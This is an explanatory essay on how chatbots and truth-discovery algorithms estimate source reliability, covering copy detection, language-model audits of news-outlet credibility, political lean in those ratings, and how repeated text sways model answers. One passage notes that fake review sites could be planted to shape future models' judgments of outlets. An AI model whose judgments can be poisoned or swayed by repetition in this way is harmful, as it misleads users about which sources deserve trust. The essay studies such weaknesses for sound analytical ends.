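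Young and de‐Wit tested this with 724 people, who read neutral experts' findings on a government's tax policy and then saw an invented newspaper's headline about it. People thought the newspaper was less biased and more expert when the evidence supported its headline better. A second headline, about crime policy, was about 11 points more persuasive on a 100-point scale if it went against the direction of the first, while the model had predicted only 3 points. The model predicted people's views of the newspaper's leaning fairly well (a correlation of 0.58) but not their views of how strongly biased it was (0.16).

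The same idea applies to the hotel that padded its record with tide times. A chatbot learns very little if the hotel's website says that the rooms are quiet, but it should probably believe the website if it warns of building work next door. A single score for the hotel can't distinguish these claims, even if it covers only what the hotel says about itself.

### Breaking the tie

The simulated agents knew about only one yes-or-no claim, usually started with moderate trust, and had no other way to find out whether a source was right. Their failures therefore don't prove that no system can recognise a good source. The bootstrapping problem is more general, but it only means that a listener needs some information from outside the source to tell a good source from a backwards one.

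A language model has a lot of other information, and reports from many sources can supply more. Suppose its own beliefs about whether a ferry runs on a given day are right 80% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to those of the sites it is judging. By the formula for imperfect checks, it will agree with a site that is right 90% of the time on 74% of questions, and with a site that is right 55% of the time on 53%. Over 100 questions, it will usually agree more often with the better site, even though it hasn't verified any answers. With enough reasonably accurate beliefs, belief-based updating starts to work like outcome-based updating with unreliable records.

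However, the model may share errors with the sources it is judging. If it learned its ferry times from site A, or from pages that copied site A, its answers will match site A's mistakes too. It would then rate the national directory as more reliable than the islanders' page because it had already learned the directory's mistakes. Adding more questions wouldn't help, since it would only produce more of the same false agreement.

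Even one check can help. If the harbour sensor has reported "open" ten times in a row, the full calculation gives odds of 11 to 1 that the gate is open and an expected reliability of 86% for the sensor. If somebody then looks at the gate and finds it open, the expected reliability rises to 92%. If they find it shut, the estimate falls to 15%, and from then on the harbour staff can learn a good deal by reversing the sensor's reports. Another ten reports of "open" would also have raised the estimate to 92%, even if the sensor was wired backwards.

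## Does agreement among many sources show which are reliable?

A chatbot can compare sources with one another as well as with its own beliefs. If nine timetable sites usually agree and a tenth keeps contradicting them, the tenth looks like the worst of the group. Computer scientists have developed this idea into a family of methods called *truth discovery*, which estimate the right answers and the reliability of the sources together, without anyone checking either. The basic procedure is:

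1. Collect every source's answers to many questions, and take the most common answer to each question as a first guess.
2. Score each source by how often its answers match the guesses.
3. Hold the vote again, giving more weight to sources with higher scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers stop changing.

Suppose that after the first vote on 100 questions, one site matches 90 of the guesses and two others match 60 each. One question is whether a ferry runs on Saturday or Sunday. The best site lists Sunday and the other two list Saturday, so Saturday won the first vote. In the second vote, a site that is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds of its answer by 9, and a site that is right 60% of the time multiplies them by 1.5. Sunday therefore wins by 9 to 2.25, or 4 to 1. Changing the guess to Sunday raises the best site's score to 91 and lowers the other two to 59 each.

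### From patient records to the web

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed an early method for estimating each observer's error rates when nobody knows the right answer. They designed it for medical records, where observers may disagree about a patient. The model can give an observer different error rates for different conditions, so it can describe a doctor who often misses an illness but rarely diagnoses one that isn't there. The EM algorithm, which Dawid and Skene called slow but sure, keeps a probability for every possible answer rather than choosing one in each round.

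TruthFinder (Yin and colleagues, 2008) applied the same loop to websites. It calculated a claim's probability as the chance that at least one of the sites making it was right, and ignored the sites that gave other answers. This tends to produce very high scores. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, ran a simplified TruthFinder on online bookshops' lists of authors. It rated 46 of the shops as 91% accurate on average, but they were right about only 54% of the books that somebody had checked.

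Google researchers later tried truth discovery on a far larger scale in *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015). They used 16 programs to extract 2.8 billion facts, such as Barack Obama's nationality, from more than two billion web pages. The programs misread pages much more often than the pages were wrong, so the model had to estimate separately whether a page stated a fact and whether the fact was true. Otherwise, a good page would get a lower score because of a program's mistakes. The model started by assuming that every source was right 80% of the time, then ran the loop. If a page had too few facts to score, the model could pool them with facts from other pages on the same site.

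The researchers computed trust scores for 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites. They examined 100 sites that scored above 0.9, sampling ten facts from each, and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 scored above 0.5 on PageRank, Google's measure of how prominent a page is in the network of links. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% for PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trust. So the trust scores measured something other than popularity. But this check covered mainly the top of the range, and it didn't show whether sites that scored 0.6 were right 60% of the time.

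### What agreement can reveal

Truth discovery depends on two assumptions. The sources must be better than chance on the whole, and their errors must be independent given the truth. That is, once we know the right answer, an error by one source doesn't make an error by another more or less likely.

When both assumptions hold, agreement can reveal a surprising amount. Suppose three sites answer the same yes-or-no questions. Sites 1 and 2 agree on 74% of them, sites 1 and 3 on 66%, and sites 2 and 3 on 62%. Let *a*, *b* and *c* be each site's share of right answers minus its share of wrong ones, so a site that is right 90% of the time has 0.8. If errors are independent, the share of questions on which two sites agree, minus the share on which they disagree, is the product of their two numbers:

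*ab* = 0.48, *ac* = 0.32, *bc* = 0.24

So *a*² = (0.48 × 0.32) / 0.24 = 0.64. If *a* is 0.8, site 1 is right 90% of the time. The same method gives 80% for site 2 and 70% for site 3, all without anyone checking the answers.

But *a* could also be −0.8, which would make the sites right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time. They would still agree with each other exactly as often. The data fit equally well if you reverse the assumed correct answer to every question and replace each source's accuracy *p* with 1 − *p*. Adding questions or sites doesn't help unless we also know something like how many of the claims are true. A group of sources therefore has the same problem as the single harbour sensor. Truth discovery starts with a vote, so it usually arrives at the version in which most sources are good. If most are worse than chance, it will rank the sources in reverse, with the worst scoring highest.

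Questions with many possible answers are much easier. Suppose a ferry runs on one day of the week, and two independent sites are each right only 40% of the time, with their mistakes spread evenly over the other six days. Both list the right day 16% of the time and the same wrong day only 6%, so when they agree, they are usually right, even though each site is usually wrong. For such questions, Dong and colleagues require only that an independent source give the right answer more often than any particular wrong one.

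In his 2005 book *Against Coherence*, Erik Olsson argued that agreement between independent reports can't make a claim more credible if none of the reports has any credibility on its own. If a source is equally likely to make a report whether or not it is true, that report doesn't change the odds that the claim is true, and neither do further reports of the same kind.

Agreement between independent sources can be strong evidence even when each source has only a little credibility. Suppose two people who have never met both name ticket 417 as the winner of a draw with 1,000 tickets. If both are guessing at random, the probability that ticket 417 won is still 1 in 1,000. If each has a 10% chance of knowing the result and otherwise guesses, the first report raises the probability to 10% and the second raises it to 93%.

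Agreement may also be better evidence about the sources than about their claims. *Reliability conducive measures of coherence* (2007) starts from earlier proofs which strongly suggest that reports that fit together better aren't always more likely to be true, on any non-trivial measure of fit. But on some measures, a better fit makes it more probable that the sources are reliable, at least in the simplest case. One of these, Shogenji's measure, compares the probability that all the claims are true with what it would be if the claims were unrelated.

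### When most of the votes come from one place

Two reports are *independent* when neither copies the other and their errors have no common source. Suppose five outlets answer yes-or-no questions. Three of them repeat whatever one news agency reports, and the agency is right 60% of the time. The other two do their own reporting and are each right 80% of the time. The three that repeat the agency always form a majority, so the majority is right only 60% of the time. Either of the other two outlets alone would be more accurate than the majority.

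If all five had worked independently with the same accuracies, the majority would have been right 82% of the time. If you knew about the copying and counted the three copies as one vote, the figure would be 83%.

Truth discovery makes this worse if it ignores copying. The agency's answer always wins the first vote, so the three copies score 100%. Each independent outlet agrees with the agency only 56% of the time, so it looks barely better than a coin flip. The next round gives the copies even more weight, and later rounds never correct the scores. In simulations where most sources were copiers, Dong and colleagues similarly found that methods that scored sources but ignored copying did worse than a simple vote.

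False reports often spread across the web in this way. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, cites a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report that United Airlines had gone bankrupt a second time.

The majority of sources can be wrong even on routine data. *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) examined figures that 55 stock-market sites and 38 flight sites published in 2011. Only 70% of the correct values came from more than half of the sources, and over 10% had no more support than a wrong alternative. Some sites shared data, often of low quality. Truth-discovery methods found the right value for 96% of items on average, but none was consistently the best, and poor estimates of the sites' trustworthiness or of copying between them could make the results worse. The study set the "right" stock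 values by a vote among five well-known financial sites, so the stock test partly measured agreement with other sources.

### Catching copies by their mistakes

Two sites that share the same unusual mistakes have probably copied, whereas sharing many right answers may only mean that both are good. To calculate the odds of copying in their bookshop data, Dong and colleagues started with a 20% chance that any two sources were dependent, and assumed that a copier copies 80% of its answers and that independent answers are wrong 20% of the time. Under those settings, for questions about the day of the week, each shared right answer multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2, each shared wrong answer multiplies them by about 24, and each disagreement divides them by 5.

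Suppose two sites agree about the ferry on eight of ten days. The probability of copying is 4% if all eight shared answers are right, but 95% if two of them are wrong.

Detecting copying this way requires knowing which answers are wrong, so it has to be part of the loop. In each round, the program estimates who copied whom, discounts the copied votes, and updates the answers and the scores. It has to look for copying from the first round. Otherwise the copied answers win the first vote, and the program then treats the sources' shared mistakes as correct answers.

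Dong and colleagues' example has five sources that list the employers of five researchers. Sources 4 and 5 copy source 3, with some changes. A simple vote gets three of the five researchers wrong, and TruthFinder accepts everything in source 3. The method that detects copying has all five right by the fourth round, and its scores end up very close to the truth:

| Source | Share actually right | Score after round 1 | After round 4 | After round 11 |
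|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 4 (copies 3) | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| 5 (copies 3) | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.21 |

They also tested it on 877 online bookshops, checking the authors listed for 100 random books against the covers. A simple vote got the authors right for 71 books. Scoring the shops without looking for copying raised this to 79, looking for copying without scoring the shops raised it to 83, and doing both raised it to 87. Shops that others copied weren't especially accurate. A vote among just the ten most copied shops would have been right 58% of the time.

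Copy detection can fail in several ways. If a site copies only from an excellent source, the two share few mistakes, so the copying is hard to detect. The answers will still be right, but the system will be too confident in them if it counts the copy as independent evidence. Independent sites can also look like copies when they make the same mistake, such as missing a timetable change. Dong and colleagues partly deal with this by treating a common false answer as weaker evidence of copying than a rare one. Yes-or-no questions have only one wrong answer, so sites often share mistakes by coincidence. If the questions in the example with two shared mistakes were yes-or-no, the same arithmetic would give about 34% instead of 95%. A single false story, like the Jobs obituary, provides no pattern to detect.

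Sources that copy one another deliberately can avoid detection. Dong and colleagues simulated a group of sources trying to get one false value accepted against 25 ordinary sources. When the group's members copied everything from one another, even 1,000 of them failed. When they copied only half of their other answers and filled in the rest at random, six were enough. When they copied 80% of their other answers from a source that was right about everything else, four were enough. This last group padded its record with correct answers, as the hotel did with tide times. But getting five false values accepted this way took more than 700 sources.

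Some sites take their data from others, but *Knowledge-Based Trust* left out copy detection because nobody had yet made it work for billions of web sources.

### Do people discount dependent sources?

People seem to trust sources less when they are told that the sources have a common background. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, ran two experiments with 100 people each. Participants read that an economist was completely certain the UK stock market would crash within six months. Most participants thought a crash was unlikely, and their trust in the economist fell, but it rose again after two more economists made the same prediction.

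The participants then learned that all three economists had studied at the same school and followed the same theories. They became less confident in the crash prediction and trusted the economists less, especially if the school had a bad reputation. In the second experiment, nobody told participants whether the school was good or bad. Those who heard that the economists had attended the same school still became less confident, while those who heard that the economists had attended different schools did not. However, a direct comparison of the two groups was inconclusive for the crash prediction.

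This is roughly how the Bovens and Hartmann model works when sources share a background. But the participants didn't have to discover the connection themselves, which is usually the hard part on the web.

### Truth discovery with a language model

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, applied truth discovery to retrieval. Ordinary retrieval selects the documents most relevant to a question regardless of source, so it can include very relevant documents from unreliable sites. Their system gives a language model the documents from one source at a time, collects an answer for each source, and runs the usual loop of voting and scoring on a set of practice questions. To answer a real question, it checks sources from most to least reliable until it finds four with relevant documents, then takes a weighted vote.

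The language model causes a problem that older methods didn't have. If a source's documents are irrelevant, the model may answer from what it learned in training, and the source then gets credit for the model's knowledge. In one test, Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, answered correctly 26% of the time when the documents were irrelevant. Hwang and colleagues reduced this to 4% by adding a filter that replaces an answer with "I don't know" if the documents don't support it.

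In their main stress test, nine simulated sources answered general-knowledge questions. Good sources were right 90% of the time and bad ones 10%. The system used 200 questions to estimate reliability and another 1,400 to test the results. These are the shares of questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly:

| Bad sources (out of 9) | Ordinary retrieval | Simple vote | Estimated reliability | True reliability known |
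|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.612 | 0.740 | 0.737 | 0.745 |
| 3 | 0.503 | 0.686 | 0.717 | 0.719 |
| 5 | 0.409 | 0.557 | 0.672 | 0.670 |
| 7 | 0.294 | 0.327 | 0.558 | 0.558 |

Estimating the sources' reliability made almost no difference when there was one bad source, but a large difference when there were many. Using the estimates worked about as well as using the true reliabilities.

This works even though seven of the nine sources are usually wrong, because each question had nine different wrong answers and the bad sources chose among them at random. If every source answered, the right answer would get 2.5 votes on average and each wrong answer only about 0.7. On yes-or-no questions, the one wrong answer would get 6.5 votes, and the system would learn to trust the bad sources. Hwang and colleagues also generated each source independently, so their simulations contained no copying. Five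 bad sources that repeated the same false story would be much harder to deal with.

Hwang and colleagues also tried the method on real sources, using Google News and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. For two politicians and one social-media account, the estimated reliabilities were 0.18, 0.54 and 0.66, compared with 0.16, 0.61 and 0.74 according to fact-checks. This is encouraging, but three sources are very few, and the researchers acknowledge that many fact-checks are available for news claims like these. The system may often have found an existing fact-check instead of working out the truth from disagreement. They expect the method to have more difficulty with specialised topics, and the scores need regular updates because a reliable account can be hacked.

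In *Trust via Reputation of Conviction*, Iyengar (2026) applies similar ideas to AI systems as sources and proposes basing an AI agent's reputation on how often independent judges come to agree with it after considering its contributions. Unlike a simple vote, this would reward an agent that disagrees with everyone and turns out to be persuasive for good reason. But it still requires judges who don't collude, and Iyengar accepts that even a lasting consensus can be wrong if everyone has the same bias.

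### What a few checked answers add

Checking a single answer can give strong evidence of whether a group of sources is mostly right or mostly wrong. For example, the three sites were right either 90%, 80% and 70% of the time or 10%, 20% and 30%. If someone checks one question on which all three agree and finds them right, the result favours the first possibility by 84 to 1.

A few checks can also expose the copying outlets. Truth discovery had scored the three copies as perfect, so a single mistake would show that those scores were wrong. The best questions to check are those where the two independent outlets agree with each other but contradict the copies. That happens 28% of the time. The independent outlets are right in 91% of those cases, so in ten checks they would be right about nine times. These results shouldn't go straight into the outlets' scores, though, because disputed questions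 aren't a fair sample of what the outlets publish.

*Knowledge-Based Trust* also tested setting each source's starting score from facts already in Freebase, a large public database, instead of starting every source at 80%. This cut the main model's error, measured by Brier score, from 0.105 to 0.054. Giving every fact the same 11.5% chance of being true would have scored about 0.105 too, although the model with the 80% starting score ranked true facts above false ones much better than chance. Freebase also supplied many of the test answers, so the gain may be smaller for facts it doesn't cover.

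*From Appearance to Essence* (2017) compared twelve truth-discovery methods on artificial data and found that having too few known correct answers biases the comparison. A company that tests several methods on a handful of ferry times could easily choose the wrong one, especially if it checks only the big routes, whose timetables every site gets right.

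## Do language models rate news outlets as experts do?

Researchers usually test whether language models recognise reliable news outlets by comparing the models' ratings with those of professional raters, because nobody knows what share of most newspapers' claims are true.

Two organisations supply many of these ratings. NewsGuard assesses an outlet's editorial standards, transparency and accuracy, including whether it corrects its mistakes and says who owns it. Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC) rates credibility as high, medium or low, based on an outlet's factual accuracy, bias, traffic and age. These criteria are sensible, but they don't measure how often an outlet's claims are true, since an outlet can lose points for hiding its owner even if everything it publishes is correct.

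The raters at least agree with one another. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of ratings, including NewsGuard's and MBFC's, and combined them into one list of 11,520 websites. The six sets were consistent enough that a researcher's choice of rater shouldn't change the results much. But raters may agree partly because they look for the same things. *Evaluation of Reliability Criteria for News Publishers with Large Language Models* (Pratelli, Bianchi and colleagues, 2025) notes that NewsGuard's criteria largely match those of another rater, the Global Disinformation Index.

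### Nine models and 7,523 websites

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, first tested ChatGPT and later extended their audit to nine 2024 models from OpenAI, Google and Meta. They gave each model only a website's address and asked it to rate the site's credibility from 0 to 1, or answer −1 if it didn't know the site. They then compared the answers with Lin and colleagues' combined ratings for 7,523 sites.

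On the 3,077 sites that all nine models rated, the average correlation between a model's ratings and the experts' was 0.50. This is a rank correlation, which is 1 if two raters put the sites in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. A correlation of 0.50 means that a model and the experts agree roughly two times in three about which of two random sites is more credible. The models agreed with each other much more closely, with an average correlation of 0.79, which means that two models agree about four times in five. Yang and Menczer suspect the models agree so closely because they learned from much of the same text.

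Larger models answered −1 more often than smaller ones from the same company, and every model rated fewer of the less popular sites. Smaller models were more likely to rate a site they had failed to identify, or to rate the wrong organisation, which is clearly worse than declining to answer. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's website, for aldf.org, which belongs to the Animal Legal Defense Fund.

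When the models did rate a little-known site, they agreed with experts about as closely as they did on famous ones. But they mostly rated the little-known sites they had learned something about, so this agreement doesn't show that they can judge obscure sites in general.

Yang and Menczer also told the models to identify as a Democrat, a Republican or an Independent, and had them rate 2,683 sites with a known political leaning in the United States. Compared with the experts' ratings, all nine models favoured right-leaning sites as Republicans. Eight favoured left-leaning sites as Democrats, and seven did so with no assigned role. The Independent role removed the lean in five models and left a smaller one in the other four. It also brought the ratings closer to the experts'.

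Adding one sentence changed the models' credibility ratings of the same websites, so it may be misleading to say that a model gives an outlet a single credibility score. An assistant that adapts to its user's politics might also change which newspapers it rates as credible.

These models are more than two years old, and newer ones may do better. But Yang and Menczer found that larger models weren't consistently more accurate or less biased, so we can't assume that general progress has solved the problem.

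### Good, bad and middling outlets

Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, asked models to make a simpler judgment, whether an outlet is reliable or unreliable. They gave six models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick, the text of 2,286 English-language homepages. NewsGuard had rated about half of the outlets unreliable.

The models correctly identified between 85% and 97% of the outlets that NewsGuard rated unreliable. They were less accurate with reliable outlets. GPT-4o mini classified 32% of these as unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick 35%, although the other four models made fewer such errors. Loru and colleagues suggest that a homepage may not show everything NewsGuard considers, such as how an outlet handles corrections.

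Rejecting good outlets matters more outside the experiment, where bad outlets may be less common. Suppose a search tool finds 1,000 outlets, of which 900 are reliable, and uses Llama 4 Maverick to filter them. At the same error rate, the model would reject 315 good outlets and at most 100 bad ones.

For 916 of the outlets, Loru and colleagues could also compare the models' ratings with MBFC's. The models often matched more than 90% of the ratings at the two extremes, calling high-credibility outlets reliable and low-credibility ones unreliable. They differed widely from one another on medium-credibility outlets. GPT-4o mini called 75% unreliable and Llama 4 Maverick 77%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash split them much more evenly. Part of the problem is the question, since neither "reliable" nor "unreliable" describes a medium-credibility outlet well.

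Among outlets that NewsGuard considers reliable, all six models wrongly rejected right-leaning ones more often than centrist or left-leaning ones. Loru and colleagues think this probably comes from associations in the training data rather than partisan preference. If extremist rhetoric and misinformation often appear together in that data, a model may mistake ordinary conservative journalism for conspiracy material because the two share some vocabulary.

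Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, suggest that models may lean left because they follow experts who are closer to the left. For US outlets, MBFC's ratings correlated at 0.72 with Democrats' trust, 0.77 with Independents' and −0.47 with Republicans', although the Republican figure wasn't statistically significant. Following experts could explain part of the models' lean but not all of it, because Yang and Menczer found that the models favoured the left even compared with the experts, as did Loru and colleagues.

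### Why the results differ so much

Wenzel Neves and colleagues found far better agreement than Yang and Menczer did. They asked three open-weight models (Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-OSS 120B) to rate 27 American and 20 German outlets. The models' ratings correlated with MBFC's ratings for factual reporting at 0.80 to 0.84 for the American outlets and 0.86 to 0.93 for the German ones.

Prama and Islam (2025), in *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh*, tested nine models on the country's 20 most popular outlets and found an average correlation with experts of only 0.45. Models may well know less about Bangladeshi newspapers than German ones. But the "experts" were 32 survey respondents from journalism and media studies, mostly aged 18 to 29, whose ratings are a much weaker standard than professional ones. Also, with only 20 outlets, a model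 with a measured correlation of 0.45 could plausibly have a true correlation anywhere from about zero to above 0.7.

The choice of outlets can change a correlation even if the model's ability stays the same. Suppose a model can tell good outlets from bad ones perfectly but can't rank the outlets within either group. Its rank correlation with the experts will be about 0.75 if half the outlets are good and half are bad, but about zero if all of them are good. Wenzel Neves and colleagues deliberately included outlets with high, medium and low ratings, all prominent enough to appear in national surveys. Respondents gave all the outlets in Bangladesh average scores between 0.60 and 1.00, which left much smaller differences for the models to detect.

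Agreement with human raters also depends on whether the model is rating an outlet, an article or a web page. Pratelli and colleagues gave GPT-4o 352 Italian news articles, with the names of the publishers and authors removed, and asked it questions that professional raters ask. They measured its agreement with human annotators using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two raters agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. Kappa was 0.71 for whether an article negatively targeted a person or group, but only 0.21 for how biased the article was and 0.17 for how sensational it was. GPT-4o was stricter than the annotators, rating 84 articles as completely neutral in tone compared with their 188.

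When Pratelli and colleagues merged the four possible answers into two, kappa rose to 0.48 for bias and 0.55 for sensational language. GPT-4o's judgments hadn't improved, because the researchers had only regrouped its existing answers. Most of its disagreements had been between neighbouring answers, such as "neutral" and "quite neutral", and merging removed many of them. The choice of answer options can therefore determine whether agreement looks poor or respectable.

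Agreement was worst for individual search results. Landrove, Fernández-Pichel and Losada (2026) found in *On the Viability of Exploiting Large Language Models for Misinformation Annotation* that, under certain conditions, models could estimate reasonably well how useful a result was and whether it supported a claim, but their judgements of its credibility showed "almost no agreement" with people's.

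One likely reason is that a model can learn a famous newspaper's reputation in training but has to judge an unfamiliar page by its contents. A search assistant constantly has to judge unfamiliar pages, so the high scores for well-known newspapers may be a poor guide to how well it will choose between search results. But people may be bad at judging pages too, in which case even a good model would disagree with them.

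### What agreement with experts proves

A model may match an expert rating because it learned the rating in training, picked up the outlet's general reputation, or assessed the outlet's work, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

Some evidence suggests that models remember ratings. Wenzel Neves and colleagues searched the models' explanations for the names of the organisations whose ratings the researchers were using. GPT-OSS mentioned MBFC or AllSides in 1.8% of its explanations, and Llama did so in 0.04%. Mixtral never mentioned either, but it could have learned the ratings without naming their source. A model that has learned a rating can't assess it independently.

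The evidence that models rely on reputation is stronger. Yang and Menczer's models were given only a web address, so they must have relied on information they already had about the outlet or on clues in its name. Loru and colleagues also tested models with only the address, and measured performance with F1, which combines the share of a category's outlets that a model finds with the share of its assignments to that category that are correct. Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 0.78 with the address alone and 0.86 with the homepage, while GPT-4o mini's score rose only from 0.77 to 0.79. Even Gemini's improvement doesn't prove that it assessed the content, because a homepage usually includes the outlet's name and often a description of it.

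Relying on reputation is a legitimate way to judge a source. Third-party appraisals were one of Goldman's five kinds of evidence about experts, and a person who asked a librarian about an unfamiliar newspaper would be doing something similar. But reputations go out of date when an outlet changes hands, and new outlets don't have one yet. Yang and Menczer also warn that someone could fake reputations by setting up websites with false reviews of news outlets for future models to learn from.

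Even a perfect correlation with expert ratings wouldn't show that a model can tell which outlets deserve trust, because the ratings are themselves judgments by people who chose the criteria and decided how much each one should count. A model that reproduces the ratings has learned which outlets the experts trust, including any they trust by mistake. Where it disagrees with the experts, it might occasionally be right, but only checking the outlets' claims would show this. Even if a model rates an outlet highly, it may not prefer that outlet when it answers a question.

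### Do models only simulate judgement?

The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi, who worked on Loru and colleagues' study, thinks these tests miss a more basic problem. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, he argues that a language model can't know when it is making something up, because it "cannot represent truth in the first place". In his view, it can't form beliefs or check them against the world, and can only reproduce what a judgement usually sounds like.

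Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, compare the way a model chooses one piece of text after another to a random walk along paths that the training data has made more or less likely. This process can produce both true and false sentences, and nothing in it marks which are true. A larger model estimates the probabilities better, but they are still probabilities of text. They argue that adding search or other tools makes the system more convincing without giving it what normally makes a judgement reliable.

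They identify seven differences between people and models, including experience of the world, causal reasoning and awareness of one's own errors. They call the result *epistemia*, in which plausible language replaces checking and users feel they know something that nobody has investigated.

Loru and colleagues found evidence for this view by asking each model for keywords explaining its verdict and for the words on the homepage that had been decisive. For unreliable outlets, the decisive words often included "trump", "biden" and "deep state", while "local news" was common for reliable ones. The keywords that summarised the homepages were much more similar for the two groups, which suggests the models were responding more to how outlets presented the news than to the topics they covered.

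*Decoding AI Judgment* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, describes a test in which 50 Italian speakers and a system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash followed the same procedure. Each chose five of six criteria, ranked them, looked at news sites and up to two articles from each, and gave a verdict. Both put factual accuracy first. The Gemini system consistently ranked transparency about ownership in its top three, whereas people often ranked it last and cared more about manipulative language and professional writing.

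This is decent evidence that people and models choose different criteria, but it doesn't show that the models' verdicts are wrong. Looking for words like "deep state" may be a crude way to spot unreliable outlets, but it may still work most of the time. The evidence for which words on the homepages were decisive also comes only from the models' own answers. The researchers' instructions listed the rating before the keywords, so the models may have produced the keywords after giving the rating. To show that a word affects the rating, an experimenter would have to change the word and see whether the rating changes.

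The comparison with people also fits the thesis poorly. People's verdicts had no meaningful relationship with NewsGuard's ratings. The Gemini system's verdicts agreed with the ratings more closely, though not as closely as the models' had on English-language sites. Quattrociocchi writes that people drew on external facts, earlier events and experience. But in the preprint, people gave more weight to style than the model did, and the model's use of ownership as a criterion was closer to what professional fact-checkers do. Both people and the model favored factual accuracy, which Loru and colleagues attributed to statistical correlation in the model and, probably, to reasoning in people. That may be true, but the rankings were the same, so they can't be evidence for this difference.

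In the abstract of the published paper, Loru and colleagues say more cautiously that word associations "could influence" the models' evaluations. They also say they used news outlets to study how models make judgements, not to find out whether models could replace human raters.

None of these experiments establishes that models can't represent truth. A model does produce text by choosing from a set of probabilities, but this doesn't explain how it calculates them. Keeping track of which claims are true could help a model predict accurate text, so a system trained only on prediction might learn to do it. Researchers have to test whether a particular model does, because describing text generation as a random walk can't settle the question.

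Quattrociocchi's worry is most serious for sources that look more or less reliable than they are. A model that relied entirely on tone, vocabulary and reputation could still do well in these audits, because most outlets with a professional tone and a good name probably have good ratings. It would be much less useful for judging a polished site that publishes invented stories, or a page like the islanders', which has no reputation or listed owner but lists the correct ferry times.

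## When sources conflict, do models rely on the better one?

A model can rate newspapers much as experts do but not use those ratings when it answers a question. Several groups tested for this in 2026 by keeping contradictory claims fixed and changing the source given for each one.

### Invented sources and invented facts

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, used invented facts so that the models couldn't rely on what they already knew. They took 373 fictional people, buildings, products and other things, and changed one detail at a time, such as a date of birth, to make 7,440 pairs of contradictory facts. They also made up the sources, which were government agencies, newspapers, private individuals and social media accounts. Thirteen open-weight models from 2024 and 2025 then had to choose between the two facts in each pair.

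Schuster and colleagues measured preference as the change in an answer's probability when the sources are named:

preference = P(answer A, sources named) − P(answer A, no sources named)

Suppose a model gives answer A a 52% chance over a conflicting answer B when neither has a source. If attributing A to a government agency and B to a social media account raises that chance to 64%, the model's preference for the agency is 12 points. Subtracting the first figure removes any existing preference for A itself. Each pair of facts also appeared in both orders, so that any tendency to pick the first one would cancel out.

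All 13 models favoured a fact with a named source over one marked as having no source. Eleven preferred both government and newspaper sources to both kinds of individual, and the combined ranking put government first, newspapers second and individuals last. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, while a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

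This ranking makes some sense because the invented agencies matched the subject. A civil registry might be the source for someone's date of birth, for example, and real registries usually have more accurate birth dates than strangers on social media. But both facts in the test were fictional and equally plausible, so the registry's was no more correct than the other. The experiment therefore measures which source labels changed the models' answers, not whether the models chose well. Schuster and colleagues think no ranking of sources would be right in every context.

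They also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 combinations of model and source pair, the stated preference was in the same direction as the one shown by the model's choices, but significantly stronger. In 38, it was in the opposite direction. So audits that ask a model to rate outlets will probably get the direction of its preferences right most of the time, but they may exaggerate how much those preferences affect its answers.

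When a third option, "Can't be answered", was available, seven of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 3%, although they had very little information on which to base an answer.

### Saying it twice

The preference for government turned out to be easy to reverse. Schuster and colleagues set one fact from a government agency against a contradictory fact from social media, then added support for the social media version in three different ways. The facts appeared in small tables, each headed with its source. These are the average changes in preference:

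| Support for the social media fact | Change (points) |
|---|---|
| Two copies of the table, from two accounts | 33.9 |
| Two copies of the table, from the same account | 30.0 |
| One copy of the table, naming both accounts | 6.2 |

All the models switched to the social media fact when they saw either kind of repeated table, but stayed with the government's fact when a single table named both accounts.

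The models reacted strongly to text repeated by the same account and only slightly to a second account, although only the second account can add evidence. When sites copy one another, models could therefore favor a false claim simply because it appears more often in the search results.

Software could delete exact duplicates before the model sees them, but it would have much more trouble with paraphrases. If it ignored where each copy came from, it would also delete evidence that independent sources agree. Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess each source's credibility and not to be influenced by repetition. This helped, but in most cases it didn't restore the original ranking.

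Training worked better. The researchers trained a copy of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, to give the same probabilities when a table appeared twice as the original gave when it appeared once. The training examples used newspapers and private individuals as sources, while the tests used two new types, government agencies and social media accounts. The researchers also added an instruction to consider credibility. When the repeated fact had no source and the other fact came from a government agency, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.6, a reduction of 79.2%. The copy kept 72.5% of the original model's preference for the agency.

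The trained model is harder to manipulate, but the method preserves the original model's preferences, including any mistaken ones.

### Recognising the better record without using it

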